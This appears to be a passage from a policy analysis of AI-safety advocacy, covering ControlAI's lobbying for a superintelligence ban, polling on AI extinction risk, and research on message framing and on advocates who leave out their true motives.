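A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, which isn't a vote. ControlAI's supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, 11 members of Parliament from several parties proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped draft, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, including large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The cause wouldn't matter, so the power could be used against a criminal attack as well as a rogue model. When the evaluators wrote in May, the House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment.

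In September the campaign asked for much more, a ban on developing and using superintelligence in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill, which ControlAI had drafted. More than 70 members of the two houses signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is roughly 5% of all members. The government called the bill the wrong approach. It was also a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

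The government's refusal doesn't show that candor failed. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the evaluators counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. A group with so little access might have failed with any message. But British ministers decide most of what Parliament passes, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers hasn't yet been tested on the people whose support matters most.

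ControlAI has also been working in Congress since mid-2025. Its page on its U.S. work reports more than 100 briefings for members and staff on extinction and the need for a global ban. According to the British evaluation's breakdown, little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress in person and staff at more than 90 offices over about nine months. In a March summary of its results, ControlAI (2026) also reported more than 90 offices, and a total of 279 lawmakers across all countries.

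These figures show that a lobbyist can openly discuss extinction and still get meetings in Washington, which the adviser might have doubted. But they count meetings rather than supporters, so there is no American equivalent of the one-in-three figure. Many of the meetings were with staff, who can be polite about an idea without passing it on.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported in September that two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, were proposing a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons had judged Sanders's planned bill unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress. By early December, openly argued bans had been proposed in both countries, but neither had become law.

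### What voters say

An adviser might worry more about voters' reactions than about the staff's. The public broadly supports AI safety rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by late September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

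Supporters of rules this popular hardly need to hide their motives from the public. But support for a general idea usually shrinks once opponents describe a particular bill's drawbacks. Those polls also don't show that people want to go as far as ControlAI does. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said that AI was moving too quickly, but according to the title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

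Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This is the best polling evidence for the adviser's choice of topic, because she starts with the fear that more voters put first. But in the same poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many people who rank misuse first are evidently concerned about that danger too, so she could probably mention both without putting them off.

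The Politico poll from September 13–15 supports the same conclusion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Of the 2,064 adults who answered online, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Majorities of both Kamala Harris's voters (70%) and Donald Trump's (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

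The result depends a lot on the wording. Without the people who chose "moderate," the 63% falls to 37%. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A person could easily see a moderate risk of something she considers unlikely, so the gap between 27% and 63% doesn't measure how much opinion changed over the summer.

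More usefully, Jain found that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. A senator therefore won't lose many votes by ignoring the subject or gain many by raising it. The poll came before the break-in and the warnings of September, so AI may matter more to voters now. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, so an adviser who speaks mostly to Republican offices has somewhat better reason to be cautious.

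Politico's pollsters were surveying the public while Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism, so the poll was a crude test of what happens when the public is told that safety advocates have strange beliefs. Forlini noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. It's hard to say whether the campaign contributed to that growth, or even whether it failed, because the heads of leading AI companies were issuing their own warnings at the same time and many respondents may never have heard of effective altruism. Fear of AI might have risen further without the attacks.

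On the poll question closest to the subject of motives, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. So a fair number of people already suspect a hidden profit motive. Neither poll measured how people would feel about an advocate who warned of one danger while privately fearing another.

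### Testing one message against another

Polls can't show how an argument affects the people who hear it. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign people to hear different arguments. The experiments on whether extinction headlines distract from present harms did this, but they measured worry, not support for a law. The British experiment that a technology founder cited against leading with extinction measured how willing people were to act. That is a higher bar than agreeing with a policy, and an argument can persuade a senator's staffer without making them willing to protest.

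*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard science book talk in March 2026. The researchers asked people before and after the talk how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how high a priority it should be. Their answers can show how an audience responds to a direct argument about extinction. But nobody in the study heard a different argument, and people who attend a book talk aren't typical of voters, or of senators.

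There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies the reason people are given for the same AI bill among misuse, loss of control and extinction. The nearest parallel is climate policy, which advocates often defend as a way to reduce asthma or dependence on foreign oil when talking to people who don't care much about the climate.

Myers and colleagues, in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), had about 1,100 Americans read an article that treated climate change as a threat to the environment, to public health or to national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article seemed to backfire with some readers who already doubted climate change, making them angry. But the researchers measured emotions, and a hopeful reader may still oppose a carbon tax.

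In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Bernauer and McGrath gave Americans several alternative reasons for cutting emissions, including better health. They found that none raised policy support noticeably more than the usual argument about the risks of climate change.

A much larger study suggests that most messages have small effects. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. Frightening facts about climate change produced the largest increase in the proportion of people who shared information, about 12%. None of the approaches persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting. If AI is similar, frank talk of extinction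 may spread further than talk of bioweapons without changing many minds about a bill.

These results give the adviser less reason than she thinks to avoid mentioning her main fear, because the more palatable argument often adds little support. But they don't show that candor would help her. An important difference is that the climate experiments tested a change of emphasis, whereas the adviser's critics accuse her of concealment. Nearly everyone has heard of climate change, so a voter who hears an environmental group talk about asthma can guess what else the group cares about.

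### When people discover the other motive

The closest evidence on concealment comes from business negotiations. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) studied people who mislead others by saying only true things. For example, a seller asked whether a used car is reliable might answer that it started perfectly this morning, leaving out that it has broken down twice this month. In experiments, negotiators who did this tended to get better deals than honest ones, but they were more likely to reach no deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out.

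The speakers thought they had been fairly honest because every word was true, but the people they misled cared about the false impression. The adviser's defenders and Leahy disagree in much the same way. Listeners judged a misleading true answer especially harshly when it was a reply to a direct question. This supports the grant reviewer's view that a direct question makes a moral difference, and it suggests that the adviser would be judged most harshly for dodging a staffer's question about takeover.

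But a car buyer and a seller want opposite things, and the buyer loses money if the seller misleads him. The adviser isn't after the staff's money, and the staff lose nothing by acting on the bioweapons argument if it is sound. The experiments don't show whether the staff would be briefly annoyed and then support the bill, or would mind more than the car buyer because they had relied on her as an expert.

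Another study found that experts can often advocate openly without losing credibility. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to urging a specific policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and readers may have disliked nuclear power more than advocacy. The study gives some support for telling the staff about takeover at the start.

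People may also care less about who wrote an argument than critics suppose. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 1,600 Americans read an argument for a policy they probably had no firm view on, such as geoengineering. An AI model wrote all the arguments, but some participants were told that a human expert had written theirs, others were told that an AI model had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The arguments moved support by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. However, the study didn't test the effect of a hidden motive, because no participant was told that the writer wanted the policy for a reason the argument left out.

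### What nobody has measured

Whether the adviser gains support by not mentioning takeover depends on how likely the staff are to find out and how they would react. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 100 offices would support her bill after hearing only about bioweapons, and 40 would if she also mentioned takeover. Suppose too that only 10 in 100 would still support it after discovering what she left out. Leaving out takeover would then gain her ten offices if none found out and lose her thirty if all did. Her support would be the same either way if a quarter of the offices found out.

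The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If offices that found out were only mildly annoyed, and 30 in 100 still supported her, silence would not lose her support overall even if half the offices found out. If mentioning takeover lost her no support, silence could never help her and any discovery would hurt. An adviser who keeps returning to the same offices should also assume a higher chance of discovery than one who visits once.

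Researchers have a rough estimate of only one of these numbers. ControlAI's results suggest that between a third and a half of British lawmakers who accept a meeting will publicly support a statement after a frank briefing, though Britain is a different country and supporting a statement is a much easier request than a vote. Nobody seems to have measured how many would agree after hearing only about misuse, how often lawmakers discover an advocate's unstated motive, how they respond, or whether the damage spreads to other advocates. It might spread if, for example, a staffer decided that everyone who warns about bioweapons is really worried about something else.

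An experiment on the public could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could show people the same testing bill with one of four arguments for it: misuse alone, loss of control, extinction, or misuse with a sentence admitting that the speaker worries more about takeover. They could later tell half of the misuse-only group that the speaker worries more about takeover, and see whether support for the bill, or for her next bill, fell. If support is near 50%, they would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two of the arguments. Online panels can supply that many.

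Congress has too few offices for a trial to reliably detect small differences. With 100 offices in each group, which would take up most of Congress, the same calculation shows that researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Such a trial would detect a large penalty for mentioning takeover, but probably not the modest one in the example above.

A trial in Congress would also require some lobbyists to deliberately leave out their main concern, which is what the critics object to. An advocacy group could avoid this by telling every office about both dangers and choosing at random which to raise first. This would be honest and fairly cheap, but it would measure only the effect of emphasis, not how staff react to discovering that a lobbyist had left out a concern.
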